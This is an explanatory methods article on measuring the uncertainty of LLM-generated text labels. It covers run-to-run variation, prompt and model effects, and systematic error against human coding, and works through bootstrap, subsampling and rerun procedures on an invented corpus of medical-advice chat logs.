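# Estimating the uncertainty of LLM-generated labels with random subsamples and the bootstrap

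## LLM labels, their errors and the idea of resampling

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Social scientists use LLMs to sort documents into categories, for example bills in Congress by policy topic, speeches by whether they use emotive rhetoric, and students' study goals by how specific they are. The corpus is the full set of documents that the LLM labels, and an LLM label is the category it assigns to a document. Researchers then report a figure computed from the labels, most often the share of documents in a category.

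That figure comes without a margin of error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Your Uncertainty*, contrast LLMs with traditional statistical models, which supply standard errors or confidence intervals along with their estimates. Users of LLMs have to work out the uncertainty themselves. One way is resampling, in which the researcher recomputes the figure on many random selections from the data and measures how much it varies. How much this variation reveals depends on the kind of error in the labels.

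### From codebook to label

Labelling starts with a codebook, a written set of rules for deciding which category an item belongs to. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) works through an example from education research in which students type their goals for the coming week into a simple question-and-answer chatbot. A goal as broad as preparing for the tutorial scores 0. It scores 1 if the student says which tutorial and mentions reading the materials, and 2 if the student specifies the five assigned articles.

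The researcher puts these rules into a prompt, the text that the LLM receives. Most LLM systems divide the prompt into a system prompt, which holds the context, the rules and the answer format, and a user prompt, which holds the item. A script calls the LLM once per item, using the same system prompt each time, and stores each label. A corpus of 100,000 items therefore takes 100,000 calls.

In each call, the LLM calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If the prompt allows only "yes" or "no", the label depends on two probabilities. The software may always choose the more likely answer, or it may draw one at random according to the probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how random the draw is. If it always chooses the more likely answer, an item with a 55% probability of "yes" gets the same label as one with a 99% probability.

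*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) treats the codebook as the main way to influence label quality in large projects. It cites earlier work by Halterman and Keith on political concepts such as protest. They found that giving an LLM the codebook text, and not just the category name, materially changed the validity of the measurements.

People can apply the same codebook, which may still be cheaper in small projects. Fang and colleagues write that manual labelling at scale is often costly, slow and inconsistent between coders. If a coder needs one minute per item, 100,000 items take about 1,670 hours, or roughly 42 weeks of full-time work, not counting the time needed to check coders against each other.

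Careful human reading is still the standard. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025), an econometric framework for research with these tools, starts with the measurement that researchers would be satisfied to use if they could scale it up. This is usually the label that they or a subject expert would assign after reading each text. The human label is the category that a trained coder assigns under the codebook. A natural target quantity is then the share of the corpus that human coders would put in a given category, and an interval around the LLM's figure should contain that share.

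### Four sources of uncertainty

The figure depends partly on which items were chosen. If a researcher has chat logs from March and wants to describe the whole year, logs from another month would have given a different share. A larger random sample from the year reduces this uncertainty. The uncertainty disappears if the question is only about the logs in hand.

Labels also vary randomly between runs, so the same LLM with the same prompt can label an item differently the second time. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked GPT-4o 100 times which of two business models it preferred. The probability it gave to one of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. The range persisted with the temperature at zero, which they attribute to hardware and to rounding in the calculations. Ludwig and colleagues note that users cannot control the temperature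 of many reasoning models. When the labels are used to calculate a share over many items, though, changes in one direction tend to cancel changes in the other.

The effect of the prompt and model is different, because the same choice applies to every item in the corpus. Camuffo and colleagues found that merely rearranging the clauses of a question shifted the result by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. Asking the LLM to answer as an environmental activist instead of the start-up's founder shifted it by 85 points, though changing the role arguably changes the question too. These figures come from a single pair of business models and LLMs from 2024 and 2025, so they are poor guides to other tasks.

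*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a different pattern when three LLMs rated 141 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. The choice of LLM accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Reruns also accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average, although they added a good deal of noise to single ratings. Labelling more items with one prompt and one model does not reduce the effect of either choice.

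LLM labels can also contain systematic errors relative to human coding. For example, an LLM might flag every conversation that mentions a doctor when the codebook asks for requests for medical advice. Rerunning the LLM or labelling more conversations repeats the mistake, so the labels can be perfectly stable and still give the wrong share of conversations that request advice. Messing's framework measures reliability, and Messing notes that assessing correctness separately requires outside ground-truth labels. Ludwig and colleagues likewise conclude, from econometrics, that researchers cannot assess the size or pattern of an LLM's errors without a human-labelled validation sample.

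Other researchers classify the sources of error differently. Zhang and colleagues list opaque training, sensitivity to wording and the randomness of text generation. Camuffo and colleagues list five sources, including vague definitions of the concept and mistakes in extracting the label from a longer answer. The division into items, runs, prompts and models, and systematic error is convenient here because each requires different evidence: more items, repeated runs, alternative prompts and models, or human labels.

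Human labels are also an imperfect reference. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 LLMs and three doctoral students (the authors themselves) label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using identical codebooks. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. In the seven studies where the students agreed more, their agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest LLM scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students' agreement was only 0.28. The LLMs also disagreed with each other on the same texts that the students disagreed on. The students had no training session and did not discuss hard cases, so a practised team would probably have agreed more.

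Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels should not automatically win when they differ from LLM labels. A better codebook can close part of the gap. When they wrote clearer rules for one of the studies, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise warns that a mismatch may come from an LLM that misapplies a clear rule, from a codebook that is ambiguous or incomplete, or from a reference label that the codebook does not support. A new prompt helps in the first case, but in the other two it may raise agreement without improving the measurement. "Systematic error" therefore means error relative to particular coders and a particular codebook.

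### Sensitivity and specificity

In an invented corpus of 100,000 chat logs, a researcher wants to find the conversations where a user asks for medical advice. The LLM flags 12,500 logs, so the raw share, the fraction that the LLM puts in the category with no correction, is 12.5%. Human coders reading every log would flag 10,000, or 10%. This example treats 10% as the true share to compare estimates with, though nobody would know it in a real project.

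The researcher draws 1,000 logs at random and has people code them. Each log in this human-labelled subsample then has two labels.

| | Human flags | Human does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM flags | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| LLM does not flag | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the proportion of actual positives that the LLM labels correctly. Humans flagged 100 logs and the LLM flagged 80 of them, so sensitivity is 80/100 = 0.80. Specificity is the same proportion for actual negatives, here 855/900 = 0.95. Which category counts as positive is a convention, as *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* points out, and swapping the categories would swap the two numbers.

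The LLM and the human coders agree on 935 of the 1,000 logs. The other 65 consist of 45 false alarms and 20 misses, so the LLM flags 25 logs too many, which gives a raw share of 12.5% instead of 10%. There are more false alarms than misses because the 5% false alarm rate applies to 900 of the 1,000 logs. If the two kinds of error had been equal in number, the raw share would have been right despite the individual mistakes. Sensitivity and specificity can be used together to correct the raw share.

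The values 0.80 and 0.95 are estimates that depend on which logs are sampled. The subsample in this example matches the corpus exactly, which a real one would not. In another random sample of 1,000 logs, the humans might flag 94 and the LLM might catch 76 of those, for a sensitivity of 0.81.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation across repeated draws of the data. For a proportion p from n independent draws, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example, only the 100 logs that humans flagged, out of the subsample of 1,000, show how often the LLM misses positives. Sensitivity is estimated from those 100 logs, so its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. Specificity is estimated from the other 900, and its standard error is only about 0.007.

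A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a fixed rule. A 95% rule should produce ranges that contain the target quantity in 95% of repeated studies, but any single range either contains it or does not. People often misread the 95% as the probability that the true value lies in a particular interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, lists this among the common errors, even for people with advanced statistical training.

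Coverage is how often, over repeated studies, a method's intervals contain the target. It can fall well short of the stated 95%. Messing ran a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, using LLMs to score the contests. The target was the average over three LLM judges and five prompts. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 contests, but only 78% with 2,000. The extra data had narrowed the intervals around the average for that one judge and prompt, which was not the target.

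### The bootstrap on ten labels

A researcher would have to repeat the whole study many times to see directly how much a share varies. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed drawing new samples from the existing data instead, treating those data as a stand-in for the source they came from. His simplest example is a list of zeros and ones, which is what a yes-or-no labelling task produces.

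Say the LLM has labelled ten chat logs, with 1 for flagged and 0 for not flagged:

0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1

The ordinary bootstrap then goes as follows.

1. Compute the figure of interest on the original list. Three of the ten labels are 1, so the share is 0.3.
2. Draw ten labels at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next. This gives a resample. One draw might pick positions 3, 7, 3, 10, 1, 6, 8, 2, 2 and 9. Positions 2 and 3 come up twice, and 4 and 5 not at all.
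3. Compute the share in the resample. Here the labels are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the share is 0.4.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Another draw, of positions 5, 1, 9, 6, 4, 4, 8, 7, 1 and 2, gives 0.1.
5. Take the standard deviation of all the resampled shares. This is the bootstrap standard error. The range that holds the middle 95% of them is the percentile interval.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 1,000 resamples for a rough answer and 10,000 or more where accuracy matters. For a plain share, the formula already gives the standard error that the simulation approaches, √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 0.145. The middle 95% of the resampled shares runs from 0 to 0.6, which is wide, as one should expect from ten labels. It is still a little too narrow, because the bootstrap standard error of an average of n observations is too small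 by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), as Hesterberg shows. The shortfall is about 5% for ten labels and negligible for thousands. The bootstrap is useful because the same five steps also work for figures that have no such formula.

The resampled shares centre on the observed share, not the true one. Hesterberg stresses that more resamples cannot improve the original estimate and only help to show how precise it is. If a human coder would have flagged two of the ten logs instead of three, the resamples would still centre on 0.3, because the list contains no record of the mistake. Bootstrapping the LLM labels of all 100,000 chat logs would produce shares very close to 12.5%, not the 10% that human coders would find. Their spread reflects which items were drawn and any run-to-run randomness that affected each label separately. Every resample has the same prompt, model and systematic error, so that error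 can show up only if the data include human labels.

### Subsampling

Subsampling draws items without replacement, and draws fewer than the original list contains. For example, one could take every possible set of four from the ten labels, 210 in all, and compute the share in each. The sets have to be smaller than the list because drawing all ten would give the same labels, and so the same share of 0.3, every time.

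Politis, Romano and Wolf (2001), in *On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling*, explain the difference between subsampling and the bootstrap by what each draws from. If the original items are independent draws from some source, any four of them are also a genuine sample of size four from that source. A bootstrap resample has ten items, like the full list, but it is drawn from an estimate of the source. Subsampling therefore works under weaker assumptions. *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions* (Politis and Romano, 1994) requires essentially only that the suitably scaled figure settles into some fixed distribution as the sample grows. The bootstrap fails for certain statistics, such as the largest value in a sample, but it works for a plain share. Shares from four labels vary more than shares from ten, so a researcher who uses subsampling must rescale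 their spread before applying it to the full list.

The researcher draws the human-labelled subsample of 1,000 chat logs once, to collect new labels. Despite its name, it is not an example of subsampling, which reuses existing data, as the bootstrap does.

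## What the spread across random samples measures

The spread of resampled shares measures how much a share varies when different logs are randomly selected. It works as a margin of error only if the observed share differs from the target quantity because of random selection alone. The researcher with 100,000 chat logs therefore has to decide which quantity to estimate before choosing a method.

### Four possible targets

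The question "How common are requests for medical advice?" has at least four answers, depending on whose labels are used and which logs are covered.

| Target quantity | Value in the example | What the researcher does not know |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's share in this corpus | 12.5% | Nothing, once every log has an LLM label |
| Human coders' share in this corpus | 10% | The human labels of nearly all the logs |
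| LLM's share in a wider population | Near 12.5%, if the corpus is a random sample | The LLM labels of logs outside the corpus |
| Human coders' share in a wider population | Near 10%, if the corpus is a random sample | Nearly all human labels, inside and outside the corpus |

The LLM's share in the corpus comes from counting its labels. It is useful for questions about the LLM as a tool, such as how many logs a filter would pass on to a nurse. It also depends on how an LLM label is defined, since a majority vote over several runs can give a different share than a single run.

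Most researchers want to know what share of items human annotators would give a particular label. In an example from *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the target is the share of news headlines in the full corpus that human annotators marked as misinformation, which is 0.55. Three inexpensive LLMs also judge the headlines, but their answers only help to estimate that share.

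The human share is not always a single definite number. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* warns that some texts may stay ambiguous even under a well-developed codebook, and that forcing them into a category may raise agreement but reduce validity. The paper proposes reporting bounds instead. For example, if the codebook left 3,000 of 100,000 chat logs undecided and coders flagged 9,000 of the rest, the human share would lie between 9% and 12%. The paper uses disagreement among several LLMs as a rough guide to which texts are ambiguous, so that nobody has to read them all. Treating a clear text as ambiguous only widens the bounds, but missing ambiguous texts may make them too narrow. The running example assumes that every log has a definite human label.

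A claim about a wider population requires some reason to think that the corpus resembles a random sample of it. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) treats its posts as a random sample and puts a Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, around the observed share. This first interval covers only sampling variability, and later steps account for disagreement between annotators and the use of keywords to collect the posts.

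The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for AI systems, in *New Report* (February 2026). It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy as performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two LLMs can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the broader universe.

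Some targets have no sampling uncertainty. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a researcher with data on all 50 US states, or on all visits to a website. The difference in average outcome between two groups of states is a known number, so its standard error should be zero. Researchers who still report the usual standard error have implicitly changed the target to a superpopulation, an imagined larger source that produced the 50 states. Abadie and colleagues would prefer that researchers define the target before choosing the method. The standard error is zero only for descriptive figures. Whether a new chatbot interface caused more medical questions also depends on what users would have written under the old one, which no log records, so the answer remains uncertain even with every log.

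### The variance of a subsample share

Suppose the researcher draws b of the N logs at random, without replacement, and computes the share of them that the LLM labeled 1. Let yᵢ be the LLM's label for log i, either 1 or 0, and let ȳ be the share labeled 1 in the whole corpus. Let Zᵢ be 1 if log i is in the subsample and 0 otherwise. The labels are fixed, and only the Zᵢ are random.

1. Each log has probability b/N of entering the subsample, so the variance of Zᵢ is (b/N)(1 − b/N).
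2. Logs compete for places, so the presence of one makes the presence of another slightly less likely. The covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ is −(b/N)(1 − b/N)/(N − 1).
3. Write dᵢ for yᵢ − ȳ. The subsample share misses ȳ by (1/b)ΣZᵢdᵢ. The variance of this error is (1/b²)(b/N)(1 − b/N) times the bracket [Σdᵢ² − Σdᵢdⱼ/(N − 1)], where the second sum runs over all pairs of different logs.
4. The dᵢ add up to zero, which makes the second sum equal to −Σdᵢ². The bracket becomes Σdᵢ² × N/(N − 1), or NS², where S² = Σdᵢ²/(N − 1) is the variance of the labels in the corpus.
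5. Cancelling terms leaves (1 − b/N)S²/b.

For yes-or-no labels, S² is almost exactly ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is 0.125 × 0.875 = 0.109 in the example. With b = 2,000 and N = 100,000, the variance is 0.98 × 0.109/2,000, and its square root is 0.0073. The share of logs that the LLM labels "yes" therefore varies around 12.5% across random subsamples of 2,000 logs, with a standard deviation of about 0.73 percentage points.

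The list of ten labels, three of them 1, is short enough to check the formula by hand. Of the 210 possible sets of four labels, 35 contain no 1, 105 contain one, 63 contain two and 7 contain all three. The share of 1s has a variance of 0.035 across the 210 sets, which matches the formula's result of (1 − 0.4) × 0.233/4.

The factor 1 − b/N is the finite-population correction. It is zero when the subsample is the whole corpus, because there is then no sampling variation. It hardly matters when the subsample is a small fraction of the corpus. For the 1,000 logs that people code from a corpus of 100,000, the factor is 0.99, which lowers the standard error by half a percent, so they are about as informative as 1,000 logs from a corpus of ten million. When the subsample is half the corpus, the correction halves the variance.

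The correction applies only when the target is the label's share within the corpus. If the LLM has labelled 2,000 logs and the target is the label's share of the whole year's conversations, the corpus is itself a sample, which adds a second error with a standard deviation of about 0.105 points. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(0.732² + 0.105²) ≈ 0.740 points, the same as the formula gives without the correction.

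In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) use both kinds of interval. They looked for wrong labels in four published datasets by checking a random 160 examples from each, with experts deciding wherever the LLMs disagreed with the original label. In one dialogue dataset, 21.2% of the checked labels were wrong. Using an interval for a proportion with the finite-population correction, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the labels in the full dataset were wrong. They also grouped examples by the LLMs' confidence and bootstrapped the rate at which experts sided with the LLMs, but restricted this claim to the examples they had re-annotated. The rate for those examples is known and needs no interval. The bootstrap spread makes sense if readers take it to describe other examples of the same kind.

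### Rescaling to the full corpus

A standard deviation of 0.73 points is the right margin for estimating the LLM's share in the corpus from only 2,000 labeled logs. It is far too large for a share based on all 100,000. Subsampling uses a scaling rule to convert the margin for 2,000 logs into the margin for 100,000.

For a share, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Multiplying the error by √n therefore gives a quantity whose distribution settles down as n grows and is about the same for 2,000 logs as for 100,000. That is the core of the principle that Politis and Romano proved in general form. The researcher can observe the distribution at size b by drawing many subsamples, and carries it over to size N:

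1. Draw b logs without replacement, compute the share, and subtract the full-corpus share from it.
2. Repeat many times. With 2,000 logs, the middle 95% of the differences run from about −1.43 to +1.43 points.
3. Multiply the differences by √(b/N), here √0.02 = 0.141. The standard deviation of 0.73 becomes 0.10 points, and the range becomes ±0.20.
4. Subtract the upper and lower limits of that range from the full-corpus share to get the interval, 12.3% to 12.7%.

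Strictly speaking, the spread of the subsamples should be measured around the unknown share in the source. Step 1 uses the full-corpus share instead, which Politis and colleagues justify by noting that the substitution matters less as b/N shrinks. There are far too many possible subsets to use them all, but *Scalable subsampling* (Politis, 2021) explains that a random selection is enough.

The subsample has to be a small part of the corpus, because the raw spread includes the finite-population correction, which remains after rescaling and makes the result too small. The effect is slight here, 0.1035 points instead of 0.1046, but subsamples of 50,000 would give 0.07. In the list of ten labels, sets of four give 0.118, where the usual formula S/√n gives 0.153. Dividing by √(1 − b/N) corrects this exactly for a share. At the other extreme, shares from 20 logs can only be multiples of five points,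 so they describe the distribution coarsely. Politis and colleagues proved that a broad range of sizes works in the limit of large samples, but subsampling was sensitive to the choice of size in the simulations in *A Scalable Bootstrap for Massive Data* (Kleiner, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2011).

Kleiner and colleagues' bag of little bootstraps avoids the rescaling and takes less computation than the ordinary bootstrap. The researcher takes several small random subsets of, say, 1,000 logs each. From each subset the computer draws 100,000 logs with replacement, so that every log comes up about 100 times, and computes the share. It repeats this many times, and the standard deviation of the shares is the standard error for that subset. The researcher then averages the standard errors over the subsets. Each resample has the full 100,000 logs, so the spread of the shares is already on the right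 scale. A resample contains at most 1,000 different logs, compared with about 63,000 in an ordinary bootstrap resample, and the computer only has to store how often each one came up.

The reduction in computing time matters for statistics that are slow to compute. None of these methods calls the LLM again, since they all reuse stored labels. For a simple proportion, the formula √(0.125 × 0.875/100,000) gives the standard error of 0.105 percentage points without resampling.

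### A narrow interval around the wrong share

The ordinary bootstrap on all 100,000 LLM labels gives the same answer as subsampling, 12.5% plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. Human coders would find 10%, which is about 24 standard errors lower. The interval is valid for the share the LLM would find in a wider population, but not for the share human coders would find.

A larger corpus makes this worse. The LLM flags 80% of the 10% of logs that humans would flag and 5% of the other 90%, so its expected share is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.125 at any corpus size. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the size, so the interval narrows around 12.5% instead of 10%. For each corpus size, the table shows the usual 95% interval around a raw share of 12.5%, and how often intervals from repeated random samples of that size would contain 10%.

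| Logs with LLM labels | Interval around 12.5% | Coverage of the human share |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.6% to 15.4% | About 61% |
| 1,000 | 10.5% to 14.5% | About 34% |
| 10,000 | 11.9% to 13.1% | Practically zero |
| 100,000 | 12.3% to 12.7% | Practically zero |
| 1,000,000 | 12.4% to 12.6% | Practically zero |

With 500 logs, the interval is wide enough that it often contains the human share despite the error in the LLM's labels. Increasing the sample from 100,000 logs to a million narrows the interval by two-thirds but leaves its centre 2.5 points too high.

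The problem is more severe for rare categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives the example of a category that covers 0.1% of items, with an LLM that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. With an error rate that low, the LLM would look excellent in most validation tables, but about half of the items it flags are false alarms, and the measured share is 90% above the true one.

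In *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap*, Zrnic (2024) tested what happens when a researcher treats predictions as real data. An ordinary machine-learning model predicted incomes in US census records, and the target was the correlation between age and income. Over 100 random splits of the data, the resulting 90% intervals were very narrow and never contained the true correlation. Intervals from the prediction-powered bootstrap, which also resamples records with true incomes, contained it about 90% of the time.

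*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in medicine. Its simulation used LLM labels to evaluate a diagnostic model with a true sensitivity of 95%, for a disease that 10% of patients had. When the LLM's specificity was below 95%, the entire distribution of sensitivity estimates fell below the true 95%. The LLM wrongly labels some healthy patients as ill. The diagnostic model correctly clears most of them, but the evaluation counts each one it clears as a missed case. Repeating the simulation measures how much the estimate varies but does not remove this bias.

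### When every item has a label

Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025) argue in *LLM4SCREENLIT* that researchers should often report no interval. They study LLMs that screen abstracts for systematic reviews, which try to find all the relevant research on a question. Many evaluations rerun a finished review, so every abstract has both a human decision and an LLM decision. The researcher then has the whole population, so the paper calls the concept of sampling error "meaningless". Within that review, the standard error of any performance score is zero.

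One LLM in their paper, Llama 3.1 8B, found 82 of the 172 relevant abstracts in a review of 4,501. Its sensitivity in that review is exactly 82/172, or about 0.48, because the calculation includes every relevant abstract. If the researchers had drawn 500 abstracts at random, only about 19 would have been relevant, and the standard error of the estimated sensitivity would have been about 0.11.

The argument holds for the LLM's share in this corpus. Every log has an LLM label, so 12.5% is exact for that run, and an interval of plus or minus 0.2 would show uncertainty that does not exist. People have coded only 1,000 of the 100,000 logs, so the estimate of the human share in the corpus has a sampling error from the choice of those 1,000. If they had coded every log, the argument would hold for the human share too. Estimates of both shares in the wider population also have sampling error, because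 the corpus leaves out most of the conversations.

Madeyski and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty when a team codes a random sample of abstracts to decide whether an LLM can screen the rest. They also see a use for intervals when researchers compare LLMs across several reviews, where the reviews are the sample. Of the 29 screening papers they examined, seven gave some measure of variability, and five of those worked from samples. Two used the binomial formula, one used the bootstrap, and most of the others did not say how they had calculated it.

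Their advice on the calculation is more debatable. They reject both the binomial formula and the bootstrap because these assume independent and identically distributed items, which they think abstracts in a review are unlikely to be. They suggest resampling the validation sample without replacement. But if the team drew that sample at random from a fixed list, the variance formula (1 − b/N)S²/b holds for any set of abstracts, because it treats the labels as constants and only the draw as random. The binomial formula for a share is then wrong only in omitting the finite-population correction, which makes the interval a little too wide.

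Resampling without replacement also requires rescaling, which their recommendation omits. With a validation sample of 500, subsets of 400 overlap so much that their shares vary only half as much as they should, while the shares from subsets of 100 vary twice as much as they should. The objection to assuming independence is stronger when the target is a wider population, because related abstracts or several logs from one user then carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

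### What each method assumes

The variance formula for a subsample holds only if every set of b logs is equally likely to be drawn. Taking the first 2,000 logs in the file, or the 2,000 shortest, does not meet this condition. If the target is a share in the corpus, the formula requires no other assumptions about the logs.

The spread measures uncertainty about a wider population only if the logs can be treated as random draws from that population. The basic forms of the bootstrap, subsampling and the bag of little bootstraps all assume independent draws from one source. If users ask about hay fever in spring and flu in winter, logs from March are not a random sample of the year, and resampling them cannot show how the other months differ.

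A related condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the items would not change the probability of the data. Trends over time violate it, and so do clusters, such as several logs by one user. If 5,000 users wrote 20 similar logs each, resampling individual logs would make the interval too narrow. Exchangeability alone doesn't make an interval reliable, because labels from a badly worded prompt can be exchangeable and still be wrong.

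To save computing time, Politis replaces random subsamples with blocks of consecutive items. A file of 200,000 items contains 400 non-overlapping blocks of 500. This shortcut is valid for independent items in any order, and for time series with a stable pattern. Blocks from a file sorted by user or topic would differ from one another far more than random subsamples do, so the researcher should shuffle the file first.

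The bootstrap also requires a smooth statistic, one whose distribution changes only gradually when the source of the data changes slightly. Shares and averages meet this condition, but the share of the largest category does not when two categories are tied, because the slightest change determines which one is largest. Subsampling can handle such cases because it makes weaker assumptions.

*One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (2026) lists the standard conditions for subsampling and for a closely related method that draws small resamples with replacement. The distribution of the scaled error must converge to one that is continuous and not concentrated at a single point. As the dataset grows, each resample must become a vanishing fraction of it, and the number of resamples must increase without limit. In practice, all these methods can fail for rare categories. If the LLM flags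 none of 1,000 logs, every resampled share is zero and the interval has no width, even though the category may well exist in the population.

Subsampling also depends on the convergence rate, the speed at which the error shrinks as the sample grows. For shares, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is where the factor √(b/N) comes from. If a figure's error shrank in proportion to 1/n instead, the correct factor for 2,000 logs out of 100,000 would be 0.02, and a researcher who used 0.141 would report an interval seven times too wide. Kleiner and colleagues count this dependence as a practical drawback, since the bootstrap does not require knowing the rate. However, *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) notes that researchers can estimate an unknown rate from the data and use the estimate for the rescaling.

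## Measuring how far labels change when the LLM is run again

The bootstrap and subsampling reuse the one stored label for each chat log, so they can't measure how often labels would change if the LLM were run again. To measure that, the researcher has to call the LLM again, but relabelling a random sample of the logs is enough.

### The rerun subsample

1. Draw a rerun subsample at random, here 1,000 of the 100,000 logs.
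2. Keep the settings that produced the corpus labels: the exact model version, both prompts, the temperature, the reasoning effort and the answer format.
3. Label each log k times in separate calls. Here k is five.
4. Store every label with its run number, including answers that fit no category.
5. Compute the proportion of logs with the same label in all runs, a chance-corrected measure of agreement such as Fleiss' kappa, and the category's share in each run.

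Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Camuffo and colleagues advise drawing reruns at a temperature of about 1, but they allow the final labels to come from a single call at temperature 0. In that case, the reruns help find borderline cases but overstate how much the final labels vary. Reasoning effort can also change the results. When Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare two business ventures, the average score it gave rose from 55 to 65 out of 100 at the higher effort setting.

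Some projects rerun the model on part of their data incidentally. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), about 15,000 child welfare records appeared in two separate data extractions, so the model classified them twice with the same prompts. Records that appear twice may differ from the rest, which is a reason to prefer rerunning the model on a random sample.

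In the running example, suppose the five runs turn out as follows.

| Runs that flag the log | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of logs | 850 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 100 |

All the runs agree on 950 logs, or 95%. Two randomly chosen runs agree on 97.6% of logs and three agree on 96.4%, so unanimity rates from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

Fleiss' kappa adjusts the agreement between pairs of runs, 0.976 here, for the agreement expected by chance. If every run flagged 12.5% of logs at random, two runs would still agree on a log with probability 0.125² + 0.875² = 0.781. Kappa divides the observed agreement above this level by the maximum possible agreement above it, which gives (0.976 − 0.781)/(1 − 0.781) = 0.89.

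For yes-or-no labels and a large subsample, this is nearly equal to the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between logs. The total variance of a label is 0.125 × 0.875 = 0.109. Pairs of runs disagree on 2.4% of logs, and the variance within logs is half of that, 0.012. The remaining 0.097, or 89% of the total, lies between logs.

Reporting both agreement and kappa avoids confusion, because kappa can be low even when agreement is high. This happens with rare categories, where chance agreement is high. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports 92% agreement but a kappa of 0.36 on whether a data repository was available. On whether a paper cited its data, agreement was lower, at 69%, but kappa was higher, at 0.49.

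The third figure matters most for a reported share. If the five runs flag 12.1%, 12.9%, 12.5%, 12.2% and 12.8% of the 1,000 logs, the standard deviation of these shares is 0.35 percentage points. This matches √(0.012/1,000), the value expected if individual labels change independently. Over 100,000 logs, the standard deviation would be only about 0.035 points. If the shares varied much more than this formula predicts, something probably affected a whole run at once, such as an unannounced model update.

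These figures are estimates too. With 1,000 logs, the 95% interval around the unanimity rate is about 1.4 points either way. For kappa, the bootstrap has to resample whole logs, keeping all the runs of each log together, not single labels.

### How stable labels are in practice

Labels are often very stable in published reruns. *Domain-Driven Design in Practice* (Özkan, Babur and van den Brand, 2026) used GPT-4o to label whether each of 4,206 software repositories used domain-driven design, an approach that organises code around the concepts of a business. In three runs at temperature zero, 94.75% of the repositories got the same label every time. For the harder question of which architectural style a repository followed, 88.05% did.

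Özkan and colleagues also report kappas of 0.96 to 0.97 between runs, which do not fit the first figure. When three runs split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so an average pair disagrees on about 3.5% of repositories. With about 60% of repositories in the category, that gives a kappa of about 0.93, which still means the labels are very stable.

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM marked 435 exam papers on 28 criteria four times. It gave the same mark in all four runs for 97.07% of the 12,180 combinations of exam paper and criterion. The share of students who met each criterion hardly changed between runs, but 23 students passed in some runs and failed in others.

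Temperature strongly affects how much labels change between runs. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 over five identical runs on 100 samples per model, but only 0.39 when the runs used a temperature of 0.7.

### Changing the prompt and the model

Reruns under fixed settings only measure how labels vary between runs. To measure the effect of the wording and the LLM as well, the researcher labels the same logs under every combination of the two. With three wordings, two LLMs and five runs of each combination, each log needs 30 calls. If the researcher only changed the wording and the LLM together, they couldn't tell which had changed the share.

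Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, treated rewording as a problem of intercoder reliability, with each version of the prompt as a coder. Human coders are also sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ten people working from reworded instructions reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, so a small drop in agreement under rewording is normal.

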